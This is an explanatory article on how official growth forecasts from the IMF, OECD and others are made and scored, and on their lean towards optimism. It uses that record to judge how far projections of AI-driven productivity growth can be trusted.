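# What the track record of official growth forecasts implies for projections of AI-driven growth

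## How official growth forecasts are made and scored

An official growth forecast is a public body's published estimate of how fast an economy will grow in a coming year. Growth here almost always means growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies and lends to those in trouble, produces the widest set of forecasts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, also produces a set, and central banks and government budget offices forecast growth in their own economies. Many of these series go back decades, so researchers have been able to compare them with actual growth.

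These bodies now also estimate the effects of artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, in its Economic Outlook of 4 December 2026, estimated that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, provided people and firms use it more widely and intensively. If an official body went further and forecast flatly that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, how much trust would that number deserve, given the record of earlier official forecasts?

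The same OECD release illustrates the difficulty. In September the OECD expected the world economy to grow 2.9% in 2026, and in December, with four weeks of the year left, it raised the figure to 3.2%. That 0.3-point revision is within the range the OECD gives for AI's yearly effect. A small, steady effect can be real even when yearly growth figures vary by more than its size, but it will be hard to see, and a forecaster who gets it wrong may not find out for years.

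### How the IMF arrives at a number

The IMF publishes its *World Economic Outlook* (WEO) every April and October. Shorter updates in January and July give two years of growth projections for selected economies only (IMF, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). A full edition covers the current year and the next five, so the October 2026 edition runs to 2031. The April 2026 edition's database covered 197 economies (IMF, *Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

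A single model covering that many countries would lose most of what makes each one different, so the IMF combines global and country-level analysis. *IMF Forecasts* (2014), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, an internal watchdog that operates at arm's length from the IMF's board, gives the most detailed public account of this process. Each round begins with a committee of representatives from the IMF's departments, who pool what they know about the major economies, commodity prices and financial markets, and look at forecasts from a global economic model. The team that coordinates the WEO turns this into a set of global conditions and sends it to the country desks, the economists who follow individual countries.

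Each desk economist combines those conditions with information from the country's government and from other forecasters. Methods then vary a lot, but most desks keep a spreadsheet of accounting relationships that link a country's output, trade, government budget and money supply, and they fill in parts of it by judgement. The evaluators surveyed the desks and found that they used spreadsheets, judgement and the national authorities' own forecasts much more widely than formal statistical models. The choice of method depended most on what data the country had.

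The country desks then send their forecasts back up for review. The regional department usually compares its countries' forecasts with each other, and the WEO team checks that the whole set adds up. The main test concerns current accounts, the balance of each country's trade and income flows with the rest of the world. One country's surplus is another's deficit, so the forecasts should sum to roughly zero across the world. If every desk forecasts an export-led boom, the sum will be too high, because the desks will have forecast more exports than imports. Desks revise and resubmit until the figures settle. The full round took three to four months at the time of the evaluation. Staff brief the IMF's Executive Board twice before publication, but the Board does not endorse the forecasts, which remain the views of staff. The headline figure for world growth is an average of the country figures,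 weighted by GDP at purchasing power parity, which converts currencies at rates that reflect what money buys in each place.

The evaluators found that the committee's discussions centred on the near term and did not appear to produce explicit guidance on the structural forces behind longer-run growth. Across the IMF, procedures for forecasts three to five years out were less developed than those for the next year or two. An AI productivity boom is a structural force that would show up mainly at those longer horizons. Under the procedures described in 2014, nothing would guarantee that the France and Germany desks treated it the same way, though the IMF may have tightened its procedures since.

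### What forecasters take as given

Every official forecast rests on assumptions about things the forecaster does not try to predict. For the October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), IMF staff assumed that governments would keep to their established policies, that real exchange rates would stay at their August averages, and that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. Six months earlier they had assumed $82.22 for 2026. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the October forecast also assumed that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz would resume by March and that the boom in AI demand would moderate.

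A baseline is a forecast that rests on the institution's central set of assumptions, and a scenario projects what would follow if one named assumption changed. *OECD Lowers 2026 Global Economic Growth to 2.8 Pct* reported that the OECD's June 2026 baseline of 2.8% growth depended on oil prices starting to fall from the middle of the year, while a scenario in which the blockade of Hormuz dragged on put growth at 2.1%. The central assumptions can themselves be uncertain. In the April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, IMF staff published a "reference forecast" instead of a traditional baseline. It assumed that disruption from the war in the Middle East would fade by mid-2026, but the disruption had not faded by October.

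Researchers can score a baseline forecast against events, but they can score a scenario only if its condition comes true. The OECD's AI range is conditional in this way. According to Xinhua, the OECD said AI could lift growth above its current projections if use spreads and deepens, and added that fewer than 10% of people use it intensively every day at work. If use stays shallow and productivity does not move, the OECD will not have been wrong. An unconditional forecast of a half-point gain would be wrong in that case, and past errors are a fair guide to forecasts of that kind.

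Institutions forecast for different purposes, and so hold different things fixed. The IMF uses its forecasts to advise governments, design lending programmes and warn about risks to the world economy. The OECD (2014) described its Economic Outlook as a twice-yearly analysis of the next two years, covering its members and selected other countries. The evaluators judged the OECD's process the most top-down of those they compared, with strong central guidelines for each country desk. That suits a group of economies that respond to many of the same forces. The OECD's technical assumptions resemble the IMF's. In spring 2026, it assumed that energy prices would follow futures markets and that US tariff rates would stay at their early March level.

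Central banks forecast in order to set interest rates, which in turn affect the economy they are forecasting. If a central bank foresees a slump and cuts rates in time to prevent it, its forecast will turn out wrong. The path of rates that a forecast assumes therefore matters. At the US Federal Reserve, each policymaker who submits a projection assumes the path they consider appropriate, while the Bank of England has usually assumed the path that financial markets expect. Forecasting frequency also varies. Federal Reserve staff forecast 25 foreign economies eight times a year, in two-week rounds and mostly without central constraints.

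Budget offices forecast growth to project tax revenue and debt, often ten or more years ahead. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that existing tax and spending laws will broadly stay as they are, even where few people expect them to. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility bases its forecasts on the government's current policy. If Congress passes a large tax cut and growth speeds up for a year, the forecast error is weak evidence of how well the forecasters understood the economy.

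### Error, bias and typical size

To score a forecast, a researcher compares it with the outturn, the growth rate that occurred. Statistical agencies keep revising their estimates of past GDP, so the score depends on which vintage, or dated edition, of the data the researcher uses. Forecasts have vintages too. If a forecast was 2.0%, the first official estimate was 1.6%, and a revised estimate some years later was 2.3%, then the forecast was 0.4 percentage points too high against the first vintage and 0.3 points too low against the later one.

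*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) scores forecasts for each year against the figure the IMF published in the autumn of the following year, because the latest available data would mix the forecasters' errors with later changes in the statistics. Those changes can be large. When Nigeria updated the base year of its national accounts and began counting previously missed activity, including the digital economy and parts of the informal economy, its nominal GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%. Earlier forecasters of Nigerian growth could not have been trying to predict the new figures. But if statisticians take years to capture a new kind of output, a score based on early data will miss it too.

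A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the year it covers. Celasun and colleagues count a forecast for the current year as horizon 0 and one for five years ahead as horizon 5. Horizon 0 is part forecast and part data, because by October forecasters have already seen preliminary data for at least half the year. Scores at different horizons should not be combined.

Write y for the outturn, f for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts at a given horizon. The forecast error is

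e = y − f

so a negative error means that the forecaster overpredicted growth. Bias is the average error:

bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Positive and negative errors cancel in this sum, so bias picks up only a consistent lean. To measure the typical size of a miss in either direction, researchers square the errors before averaging and then take the square root. The result is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

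RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is measured in percentage points, like growth itself, and squaring makes one miss of four points count for more than four misses of one point. Celasun and colleagues found that for the median advanced economy in 2004–17, the RMSE of the IMF's World Economic Outlook forecasts was about 0.7 points for the current year in the autumn edition. It was about 1.8 points for forecasts made in the spring of the year before, and stayed near that level out to five years. They excluded 2009, the year of the global financial crisis, and years of major natural disaster or cross-border conflict, because they wanted to learn about forecasting practice and such events are close to unpredictable. Someone deciding how far to trust a forecast should probably include the crisis years, since there may be more of them.

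An RMSE of 1.8 points is terrible for a placid economy and excellent for a volatile oil exporter. The Theil U-statistic, named after the economist Henri Theil, corrects for this by setting the forecaster against a naive forecast, here the country's own average growth up to the date of the forecast:

U = sum of (y − f)² / sum of (y − naive forecast)²

A value below 1 means that the forecaster beat the naive average, and a value above 1 means that the average would have done better. Some researchers take the square root of the ratio, which leaves the dividing line at 1. Celasun and colleagues found that at horizons of three to five years, the naive average beat the WEO in close to half of all economies.

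### Scoring five years by hand

In an invented country, growth has averaged 2.0% for so long that the naive forecast stays at 2.0% throughout. Each year, a forecaster issues a growth forecast for the year ahead.

| Year | Outturn | Forecast | Error | Error squared | Naive error | Naive error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.00 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
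| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 2.25 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 8.00 | 0.0 | 2.50 |

The errors sum to zero, so the bias is zero. The RMSE is the square root of 8.00 / 5, or about 1.26 points. The Theil U is 8.00 / 2.50 = 3.2, far above 1, so the forecasts are much less accurate than predicting 2.0% every year, even though they are unbiased.

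A second forecaster for the same country overpredicts growth by exactly half a point every year. The bias is −0.5 and the RMSE is 0.5. The squared errors sum to 1.25, so U is 0.5. These forecasts are still useful despite their bias, because anyone who notices the pattern can subtract half a point and get every year right.

### Can a reader take the forecast at face value?

The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969 a test that separates these two cases. It fits a straight line through past pairs of forecasts and outturns:

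outturn = a + b × forecast + error

If a = 0 and b = 1, the best guess for growth given a forecast of 3% is 3%, so a reader can use the published number as it stands. The errors may still be large, but the forecast would not have helped to predict them. For the second forecaster above, the fitted line has a = −0.5 and b = 1, so a reader would want to subtract half a percentage point from each forecast. For the first, least squares gives a = 3.75 and b = −0.875, so growth tended to be lower in the years when the forecast was higher.

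Values of b between 0 and 1 matter for claims about acceleration because they mean that growth rises, on average, by less than the forecast does. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5 for some institution. Growth then averages 2% when the institution forecasts 2%, but only 3% when it forecasts 4%. On that record, a forecast that growth will rise by half a point would imply an expected rise of a quarter point. This estimate is rough because the line reflects every reason forecasts moved in the past, mostly recessions and recoveries, and a new technology could behave differently.

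The test is one of a group that check whether forecasts are efficient, meaning that nobody could have predicted the errors from information available at the time. *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth* (de Resende, 2014) found that the IMF's forecasts for three to five years ahead met basic efficiency standards for about 70 to 80% of member countries in 1990–2012. Efficiency is a lower standard than accuracy, and forecasts that meet it can still be less accurate than a naive average in many countries.

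All these scores come from short histories. Celasun and colleagues had 23 years of outcomes for five-year-ahead forecasts and based most of their calculations on 14. Even those 14 are not independent, because forecasts made in 2004 for 2009 and in 2005 for 2010 both missed the same financial crisis. Adding more countries helps only to a limited extent, because a global slump hits many of them at once.

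### Half a point of what?

The growth rate of GDP is how fast its level changes. An economy that grows 2.0% a year for ten years ends up 21.9% larger, and one that grows 2.5% a year ends up 28.0% larger. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year for ten years therefore leaves GDP about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the boost then stops, growth returns to 2.0%, but the level of GDP stays about 5% higher.

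Forecasters who sound far apart may thus agree. "AI will raise GDP by 5%" and "AI will add half a point to growth" are the same claim if the gain arrives evenly over ten years. If it arrives over five, it adds a full point a year for those five years and nothing afterward. A permanent half-point increase in growth is a much stronger claim, because the gap in output would keep widening, to about 10% after twenty years and 16% after thirty. A forecast of AI's effect therefore needs a stated period and quantity before anyone can compare it with another or score it. The OECD's range, for example, is for productivity growth, which raises GDP growth by the same amount only if hours worked stay the same.

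Which score matters depends on whether the forecast is used for a single year's growth or for the level of output years later. The first invented forecaster was wrong every year, yet its forecasts and the outturns both imply an economy 10.4% larger after five years. The second was much closer each year but overshot the final level by about 2.5%, because its forecasts were half a point too high every year. For someone planning next year's budget, the RMSE matters most. Claims about AI are mostly about output in five or ten years, so a small persistent bias matters more. WEO forecasts show little bias for the current and next year, but they tend to overpredict growth from two years ahead.

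## How far official forecasts lean towards optimism

The best evidence for that overprediction comes from Celasun and colleagues, who evaluated the accuracy of IMF forecasts for nearly all of its member countries. Three of the four researchers worked at the IMF. The fourth, Allan Timmermann of the University of California, San Diego, had written the previous evaluation, which covered forecasts for 1990–2003, so the team could compare those years with 2004–17.

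Besides 2009, they left out conflict years, in which fighting killed at least 100 people per million, and disaster years, in which damage exceeded 3% of GDP and the economy shrank. They also dropped a few odd cases, such as Ireland in 2015, where GDP jumped because several multinationals had moved their intellectual property there.

When each country's errors were averaged at each horizon, the median country's average error was about +0.1 points for the current year, so growth came in slightly above the forecast. The median was close to zero for the next year, about −0.3 points at two years ahead, and about −0.5 at three to five years. For a quarter of all countries, the IMF overpredicted growth by an average of more than one point a year at those longer horizons.

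These errors accumulate, so if a country had the median error at every horizon, its GDP in the fifth year would be about 1.8% below the IMF's forecast (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), even though the forecasts for the current and next year would have looked accurate. The half-point error is also as large as the hypothetical AI boost in the previous section, and close to the top of the OECD's range for AI's effect.

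With at most 14 years of data per country, it is hard to tell a real bias from bad luck. Celasun and colleagues found that IMF forecasts made three to five years ahead overpredicted growth by a statistically significant margin in more than a quarter of countries and significantly underpredicted it in about 6%. The true share of overpredicted countries is probably higher, because tests on so few years often miss a real bias of half a percentage point. Current-year forecasts showed the reverse pattern, significantly underpredicting growth in nearly a fifth of countries and overpredicting it in 3 to 6%.

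The WEO's advantage over a naive forecast also shrinks sharply as the horizon lengthens. In three quarters of economies, the squared errors of its autumn forecasts of current-year growth were less than about 0.4 times those of a forecast based on the country's past average. For the median advanced economy, though, the IMF's April forecast of the next year's growth was only about as accurate as the past average.

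### Which countries the IMF overpredicts

The median bias at two years and beyond was similar for advanced, emerging and low-income economies. But for low-income countries the IMF was already too optimistic about the next year, by about 0.35 points at the median, and for a quarter of them the bias was at least 0.75 to 1 point. The biases also varied much more among emerging and low-income countries than among advanced ones, so their group medians are less reliable guides to any one country's bias.

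Among emerging and low-income countries, overoptimism was more typical of the smaller economies. When Celasun and colleagues weighted countries by GDP, the average bias was consistently less optimistic than the median country's. A forecast for the world economy uses the same kind of weights, so it should lean less towards optimism than a forecast for a typical small country.

China probably accounts for some of this. In its 2014 review, the IMF's evaluation office found that among the G20 group of large economies, growth was significantly underpredicted only for China and in a few isolated cases in other emerging markets. Celasun and colleagues also found that forecasts for developing Asia were often too low. But in emerging Europe, forecasts three to five years ahead were significantly too high for about two thirds of countries, and forecasts for sub-Saharan Africa were mostly too high at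 all but the shortest horizons.

Fuel exporters are an exception. The IMF's forecasts for them had the largest errors in absolute terms, with a median RMSE of about 3.7 percentage points three to five years ahead, but the smallest errors relative to a naive forecast of past average growth. Their growth swings so much that its past average is a poor guide, which leaves the IMF's economists more room to improve on it.

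### What other evaluations found

Timmermann's earlier evaluation found more optimism, and at a shorter horizon. According to *Optimism Bias in Growth Forecasts* (Ismail, Perrelli and Yang, 2020), he found that the IMF had significantly overpredicted growth one year ahead in about 20% of advanced economies, 25% of Western Hemisphere countries and 35% of African countries.

Celasun and colleagues estimated that the median bias for emerging and low-income countries shrank by roughly 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points between 1990–2003 and 2004–17, depending on the forecast horizon. Among advanced economies, forecasts for one and two years ahead became less optimistic in many countries, but forecasts for three or more years ahead became more optimistic in a slight majority. They attributed this increase to growth that stayed weak for years after the financial crisis, partly because of the euro area's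 debt crisis. The increase appeared even though they had excluded 2009.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, a chapter of the 2014 review, concluded that it was difficult to argue that the IMF had a consistent institutional bias in either direction. Average errors in forecasts for the current and next year were mostly negative in the 1990s and mostly positive in the mid-2000s, so a researcher's choice of years could determine whether the forecasts appeared optimistic or pessimistic. The chapter also noted that several researchers had found no bias or had reached the opposite conclusion from Timmermann's, and that studies differed in the periods and countries they covered and in whether they included countries borrowing from the IMF.

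Most government officials surveyed for the review did not see a problem either. Three quarters said the IMF's growth forecasts for their own country were about right, 18% said they were consistently too low, and only 6% said they were consistently too high.

The disagreement narrows at longer horizons. As Ismail and colleagues summarise it, the evaluation office's companion study of forecasts three to five years ahead found some optimism in two thirds to three quarters of countries in 1990–2012. The average error was 0.44 to 0.76 points and the median 0.14 to 0.41. The bias was statistically significant in only a small fraction of countries, and the study found no evidence that the IMF's method had a built-in bias. That is a fair reading of the tests for individual countries, but only about half the countries would show optimism if errors were equally likely to fall on either side. The excess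 is less striking than it looks, though, because global shocks hit many countries at once.

The OECD doesn't forecast as far ahead, but its record is similar over the horizons that overlap. *How do the OECD Growth Projections for the G7 Economies Perform?* found no bias in current-year projections for these seven large, rich economies. Projections for the year ahead were too high, mainly because forecasters overpredicted growth during slowdowns.

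*OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (Pain, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) is the OECD's review of its own forecasts for 2007–12. It found that the OECD had repeatedly overestimated growth, first because it missed the depth of the slump and later because it expected a stronger recovery. Errors in the crisis years were larger for countries that were more open to trade and had more foreign banks. The review also found that the OECD had made errors of similar size during the first oil shock of the 1970s.

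The lean towards optimism is clear at still longer horizons. Forecasts of world growth made ten years ahead were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, according to an article published by the IMF. But most of those errors reflect the same post-2008 slowdown.

### Bad surprises are bigger than good ones

The simplest explanation for optimism is that economies occasionally collapse because of a war or a banking crisis but rarely get a windfall of the same size. Celasun and colleagues cited a count of 58 episodes since the mid-1990s in which a country's output per person fell by 20% or more. If a forecaster predicts an ordinary year every time, the forecasts will be too high on average, even if every ordinary year goes as predicted.

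The evaluation office's figures fit this account well. They show the median error, in percentage points, of spring forecasts of the following year's growth for 1991–2011:

| Country group | All years | Recession years | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | −0.29 | −6.27 | 0.00 |
| Advanced | −0.30 | −4.14 | 0.00 |
| Emerging and developing | −0.04 | −6.50 | +0.30 |
| Low-income | −0.50 | −7.03 | −0.11 |
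| Borrowing under an IMF programme | −0.43 | −7.03 | −0.07 |

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence of good forecasting than they look. Suppose each year has a one-in-ten chance of a recession, with growth of −3%, and growth is otherwise 3%. The average outcome is 2.4%. A forecaster who publishes 2.4% every year will be 0.6 points too low in nine years out of ten and 5.4 points too high in the tenth, so the errors average zero. A forecaster who publishes 3% every year will be right in nine years out of ten but have a bias of −0.6 points. For most groups, the IMF's record looks more like that of the 3% forecaster. The forecasts seem to have allowed for bad years only in emerging and developing countries.

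The OECD's projections deliberately describe the most likely outcome given the stated assumptions. Clare Lombardelli, writing as the OECD's chief economist, explained that events such as the pandemic would therefore not be part of the central scenario (*Lessons from recent OECD experience of macroeconomic forecasting*). Such projections are reasonable to publish, but anyone who uses one as an average, for instance to plan a ten-year budget, should expect growth to fall short of it.

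Rare disasters cannot fully explain the optimism in longer forecasts, though. Celasun and colleagues excluded 2009, the wars and the worst natural disasters, and still found the half-point bias at three to five years, while the bias for next year was about zero. Including the crisis years would make the bias larger. A single recession year with the typical 6.3-point miss from the table above would lower a 14-year average by another 0.45 points.

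### Growth drifts back to the average

Forecasts may lean towards optimism because forecasters expect fast growth to last. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) tested how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next, using GDP per person for up to 142 countries since 1950. Each extra percentage point of growth in one decade came with only 0.2 to 0.4 extra points in the next. If fast growth were a permanent feature of a country, it would have come with about one. Growth in the 1990s explained less than 6% of the differences in growth between countries in the 2000s.

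Their estimates for those two decades imply that a country's expected growth is 2.3% plus about a fifth of its growth in the previous decade. By this rule, a country whose income per person had grown 6% a year in the 1990s would have grown about 3.5% a year in the 2000s. The rule is an average across 142 countries, so a single country could depart from it by a lot. In 2012 the OECD was projecting growth per person of 6.6% a year for China and 6.7% for India over the two decades to 2030. Pritchett and Summers argued that such long runs of rapid growth were very rare, but said that nothing in their analysis made a sharp Chinese slowdown inevitable.

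Extrapolation alone should not bias forecasts overall. Forecasters who project recent growth forward will be too optimistic about fast growers, but they should also be too pessimistic about slow ones, and across all countries the two errors should roughly cancel.

Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro (2014), in *Growth*, studied the long-term forecasts that IMF and World Bank staff make when they assess whether a country can repay its debts. They found the baseline forecasts more optimistic than past international experience warranted. In a policy brief, *Rapid Growth in Emerging Markets and Developing Economies*, they compared forecasts of up to 20 years for fast-growing and slow-growing countries, using a sample of more than 100 countries. Forecasters overestimated how long rapid growth would last, as Pritchett and Summers would expect, but they predicted that countries doing badly would recover to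 above-average growth. Both tendencies push forecasts up.

Hellwig (2018) reached a compatible result with a different method in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*. He regressed actual growth on the IMF's forecasts and found that the forecasts resembled those of an overfitted model, which follows the quirks of past data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Economists who know a country well may be especially prone to overfitting, because they can always find a reason why the country is special.

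Forecasters also tend to assume that bad times will pass in rich countries. They estimate an output gap, the difference between what an economy is producing and what it could produce without overheating. If they think there is spare capacity, they tend to assume that it will be used up within the forecast period, which requires a few years of above-normal growth. Celasun and colleagues found that, in about a third of advanced economies, the IMF systematically overpredicted growth when it had estimated spare capacity. They suggested that the IMF stop assuming that the gap will close.

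The assumption fails when a slump permanently lowers output, as seems to have happened after 2008. Ismail and colleagues estimated that over 2003–16 the IMF's optimism grew by about 0.2 points with each additional year of horizon, after allowing for countries' planned policies, commodity prices and growth among trading partners. A forecast five years out would therefore be about a point too high. When they split the sample, the figure was 0.27 for 2003–08 and 0.41 for 2009–16. They thought lower potential growth after the crisis might explain the increase.

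If forecasters overpredicted because they were slow to believe that underlying growth had fallen, the same slowness would make them underpredict if AI raised it. The bias in the record would then partly reflect which years researchers happened to score. But the habit of expecting above-average growth from countries with no recent record of it would directly inflate a forecast of an AI boom. Celasun and colleagues recommended close scrutiny of any two- to five-year forecast that is significantly higher than a country's recent average growth, which by definition includes any forecast of a large AI acceleration.

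### Optimism spreads between forecasts

One country's forecast also feeds into another's. Ismail and colleagues found that when the IMF was one point too optimistic about growth in a country's trading partners, it was on average about 0.44 points too optimistic about the country itself. Celasun and colleagues found that for almost a third of economies, a higher five-year-ahead forecast for China was associated with overprediction of the country's own growth. If forecasters expect China to keep building, for example, they are likely to expect stronger growth in copper exporters. Because the IMF's country desks all use the same assumptions about global conditions, one mistake about a big economy can affect dozens of forecasts.

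The OECD made similar errors during the euro crisis, and Pain and colleagues found that its repeated assumption that the crisis would stabilise or ease played an important role. Growth fell short of the projections in countries where the gap between the government's interest rates and those of safer borrowers was wider than the OECD had assumed.

### Credit booms and budget cuts

Other explanations are about efficiency: forecasters had useful information in front of them and misread it.

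*Macrofinancial Causes of Optimism in Growth Forecasts* (Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf, 2021) links forecast optimism to private borrowing. It covers 218 IMF lending programmes, which are loans that come with conditions on economic policy. For each, it measures the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far lending to households and firms, relative to GDP, stood above its trend. When the gap had risen by about 8 percentage points in the two years before a programme, a fairly typical swing in the data, the IMF's growth forecast for the next two years was about 0.6 percentage points a year too high. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how strongly credit falls back after a boom. The pattern also appeared, though more weakly, in the IMF's regular World Economic Outlook forecasts and in private forecasts.

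Budget cuts are the other well-known case. The fiscal multiplier is the amount GDP changes for each unit change in government spending or taxes. A spending cut worth 1% of GDP lowers GDP by 0.5% if the multiplier is 0.5, and by 1.5% if it is 1.5. Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh looked at 26 European economies in 2010–11 and found that growth fell further short of the forecast where governments had planned larger cuts. They concluded that multipliers were larger than IMF forecasters had assumed, perhaps because interest rates were already near zero and could not fall to offset the cuts.

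Other studies support this explanation less than its fame suggests. Pain and colleagues found little evidence that it contributed significantly to the OECD's errors in the recovery. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf found an effect in the expected direction for IMF programmes, but it was not statistically significant. Ismail and colleagues found that larger planned cuts went with more optimistic forecasts, and disproportionately so when the cuts were large by the country's own standards. Misjudged multipliers probably explain some bad forecasts during austerity, but they can't explain why the IMF overpredicted growth in countries that weren't making cuts.

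### Does lending money bias the forecast?

The IMF also has a motive to be optimistic about the countries it lends to. Its rules stop it from lending if a government's debt looks unsustainable, and that judgement depends heavily on the growth forecast, because debt looks easier to repay when growth is higher. IMF staff must also agree the forecast with the borrowing government, which usually prefers a higher one.

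Programme forecasts have been too high on average. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf found that, across 306 programmes approved between 2000 and 2019, annual growth over the following two years was on average 0.76 points lower than forecast. The median shortfall was 0.4 points, though individual errors varied enormously. Much of the error came from programmes approved in 2008 and 2019, just before a global crisis, which had a median overprediction of nearly 3.1 points. Outside those two years, the median for the IMF's regular loans, which go mostly to emerging economies, was just 0.07 points. If political pressure inflated every programme forecast, forecasts made in quiet years should also have been too high.

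Comparisons with ordinary forecasts support the same conclusion. Ismail and colleagues, who focused on regular loans, found that programme forecasts were marginally less optimistic on average than forecasts for other countries. Celasun and colleagues found that forecasts for programme countries were about as optimistic as those for other emerging and low-income countries four to five years ahead, and slightly more optimistic one to two years ahead. In the evaluation office's medium-term study, forecasts were more optimistic for countries that had borrowed at some point than for countries that never had, but among the borrowers, forecasts made while a programme was running were less optimistic than others. This suggests that growth is hard to forecast in the kind of country that ends up needing the IMF, whether or not it is negotiating a loan at the time.

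The evidence of optimism is strongest for the largest loans. Ismail and colleagues describe an early study that found optimism in large programmes of the 1990s and no significant bias in the rest, and a 2014 study by the IMF's evaluation office that found significant optimism in programmes that exceeded the IMF's normal lending limits. In the 2014 study, forecasters usually corrected the optimism at the first review, a few months after lending began. This is consistent with some of the optimism having helped to get the loans approved, but forecasters also learn a lot in the first few months of a crisis.

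*On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) used the assignments of IMF mission chiefs, who lead the team for each country, and found that who got the job partly explained how optimistic the forecasts were. It also found that recessions and fiscal problems were more likely in countries whose past forecasts had been too high. Gatti, Lederman and colleagues (2023), in *Data Transparency and GDP Growth Forecast Errors*, summarise the size of the effect: overestimating growth by one percentage point a year for three years lowers growth by about one point three years later, as governments and firms borrow against income that never arrives. If that is right, some long-horizon forecasts are too high because people acted on earlier ones that were too optimistic.

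### Did the lean persist after 2017?

Gatti and colleagues come closest to extending the record. They evaluated the forecasts that the IMF and World Bank published each January for the year just starting, for 126 countries in 2010–20. The IMF's forecasts were on average 1.5 percentage points too high and the World Bank's 1.3. Without 2020, the figures were 0.7 and 0.4. The overprediction was largest in the Middle East and North Africa, where the IMF's forecasts were on average 2.9 points too high and actual growth averaged only 1%.

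These numbers aren't directly comparable with the near-zero bias that Celasun and colleagues found for the current year, though they look much worse. Gatti and colleagues report averages, which a handful of collapsing economies can drag down, while Celasun and colleagues report the median country after removing wars and disasters. January forecasts for the current year are also made earlier than the spring and autumn ones. The comparison shows that short-horizon forecasts lean towards optimism when the bad cases are included, but these differences mean it can't show that forecasts got worse after 2017, and only three of the eleven years are new.

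For the OECD, Lombardelli compared projection errors for the G7 over the 50 years to 2022. Outside the years of major shocks, errors since the financial crisis had been about as large as in earlier decades. Errors during the pandemic were particularly large. She used absolute errors, so her figures measure how far off the projections were, but not whether they were too high or too low.

The newest IMF evaluation, Aktuğ and Rezghi's *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (2025), tested whether forecasters responded sensibly to news in more than 150 countries. It found that they overreacted, especially at longer horizons, but that their response to bad news was more measured. Overreacting more to good news than to bad makes forecasts too optimistic on average, so the result is at least consistent with the older pattern.

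Nobody seems to have repeated the five-year-ahead scoring for growth in 2018–25, although the actual growth figures are now available. Anyone who does will have to decide how to treat 2020. The gap between Gatti and colleagues' averages with and without that year implies that the IMF's January 2020 forecasts were roughly nine or ten percentage points too high for the average country. In an eight-year sample, that miss alone would add more than a percentage point to the measured optimism.

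## How forecasts are revised, and what they miss

The April and October editions of the IMF's World Economic Outlook alone contain twelve forecasts of each year's growth, starting five years ahead. The early forecasts tend to be too high, and the later revisions are evidence of how quickly forecasters learn.

Suppose forecasters raise their forecast for next year from 3.0% to 3.2%, and in the past an upgrade of that size has usually been followed by another of 0.1 points three months later. They should have published 3.3% straight away. If they always acted on patterns like this, only unforeseeable news could move the forecast again, and the next revision would be as likely to go down as up. So if upgrades tend to be followed by more upgrades, forecasters are revising too little the first time.

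Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if its revisions and errors are uncorrelated with past revisions. The standard is weak because it only requires forecasters to make full use of their own earlier forecasts. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, Nordhaus found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as the previous ones.

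### Two tests of whether forecasters moved far enough

Nordhaus's test fits a line through pairs of successive revisions to the same forecast:

revision = a + λ × previous revision + residual

If λ is 0.5, an upgrade of 0.2 points is followed on average by another of 0.1. If λ is zero, the last revision does not help to predict the next. A negative λ means that forecasters tend to overshoot and then partly reverse. The test doesn't use the outturn, so researchers don't have to choose a vintage of the GDP data.

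Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, popularised a related test that compares the latest revision with the error that remains:

outturn − forecast = a + β × revision + residual

A positive β means growth tended to beat the forecast after an upgrade and fall short after a downgrade, so forecasters had revised in the right direction but not far enough. A negative β means they overreacted.

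The slope also measures how far short they stopped. Let B be the best estimate of growth given all the available evidence, and suppose forecasters keep a weight of λ on their old forecast:

new forecast = λ × old forecast + (1 − λ) × B

Rearranging gives

B − new forecast = [λ / (1 − λ)] × (new forecast − old forecast)

The left-hand side is the expected error, so β = λ / (1 − λ). Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues showed in *Information Rigidities* (2014) that this λ is also the slope in Nordhaus's test, so the two tests measure the same thing.

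For example, suppose that the old forecast is 3.0%, new evidence justifies 3.6%, and growth does turn out to be 3.6%. Forecasters who keep half the weight on their previous number will move like this:

| Round | Forecast | Revision | Outturn minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.000 | | 0.600 |
| 1 | 3.300 | +0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 3.450 | +0.150 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 3.525 | +0.075 | 0.075 |

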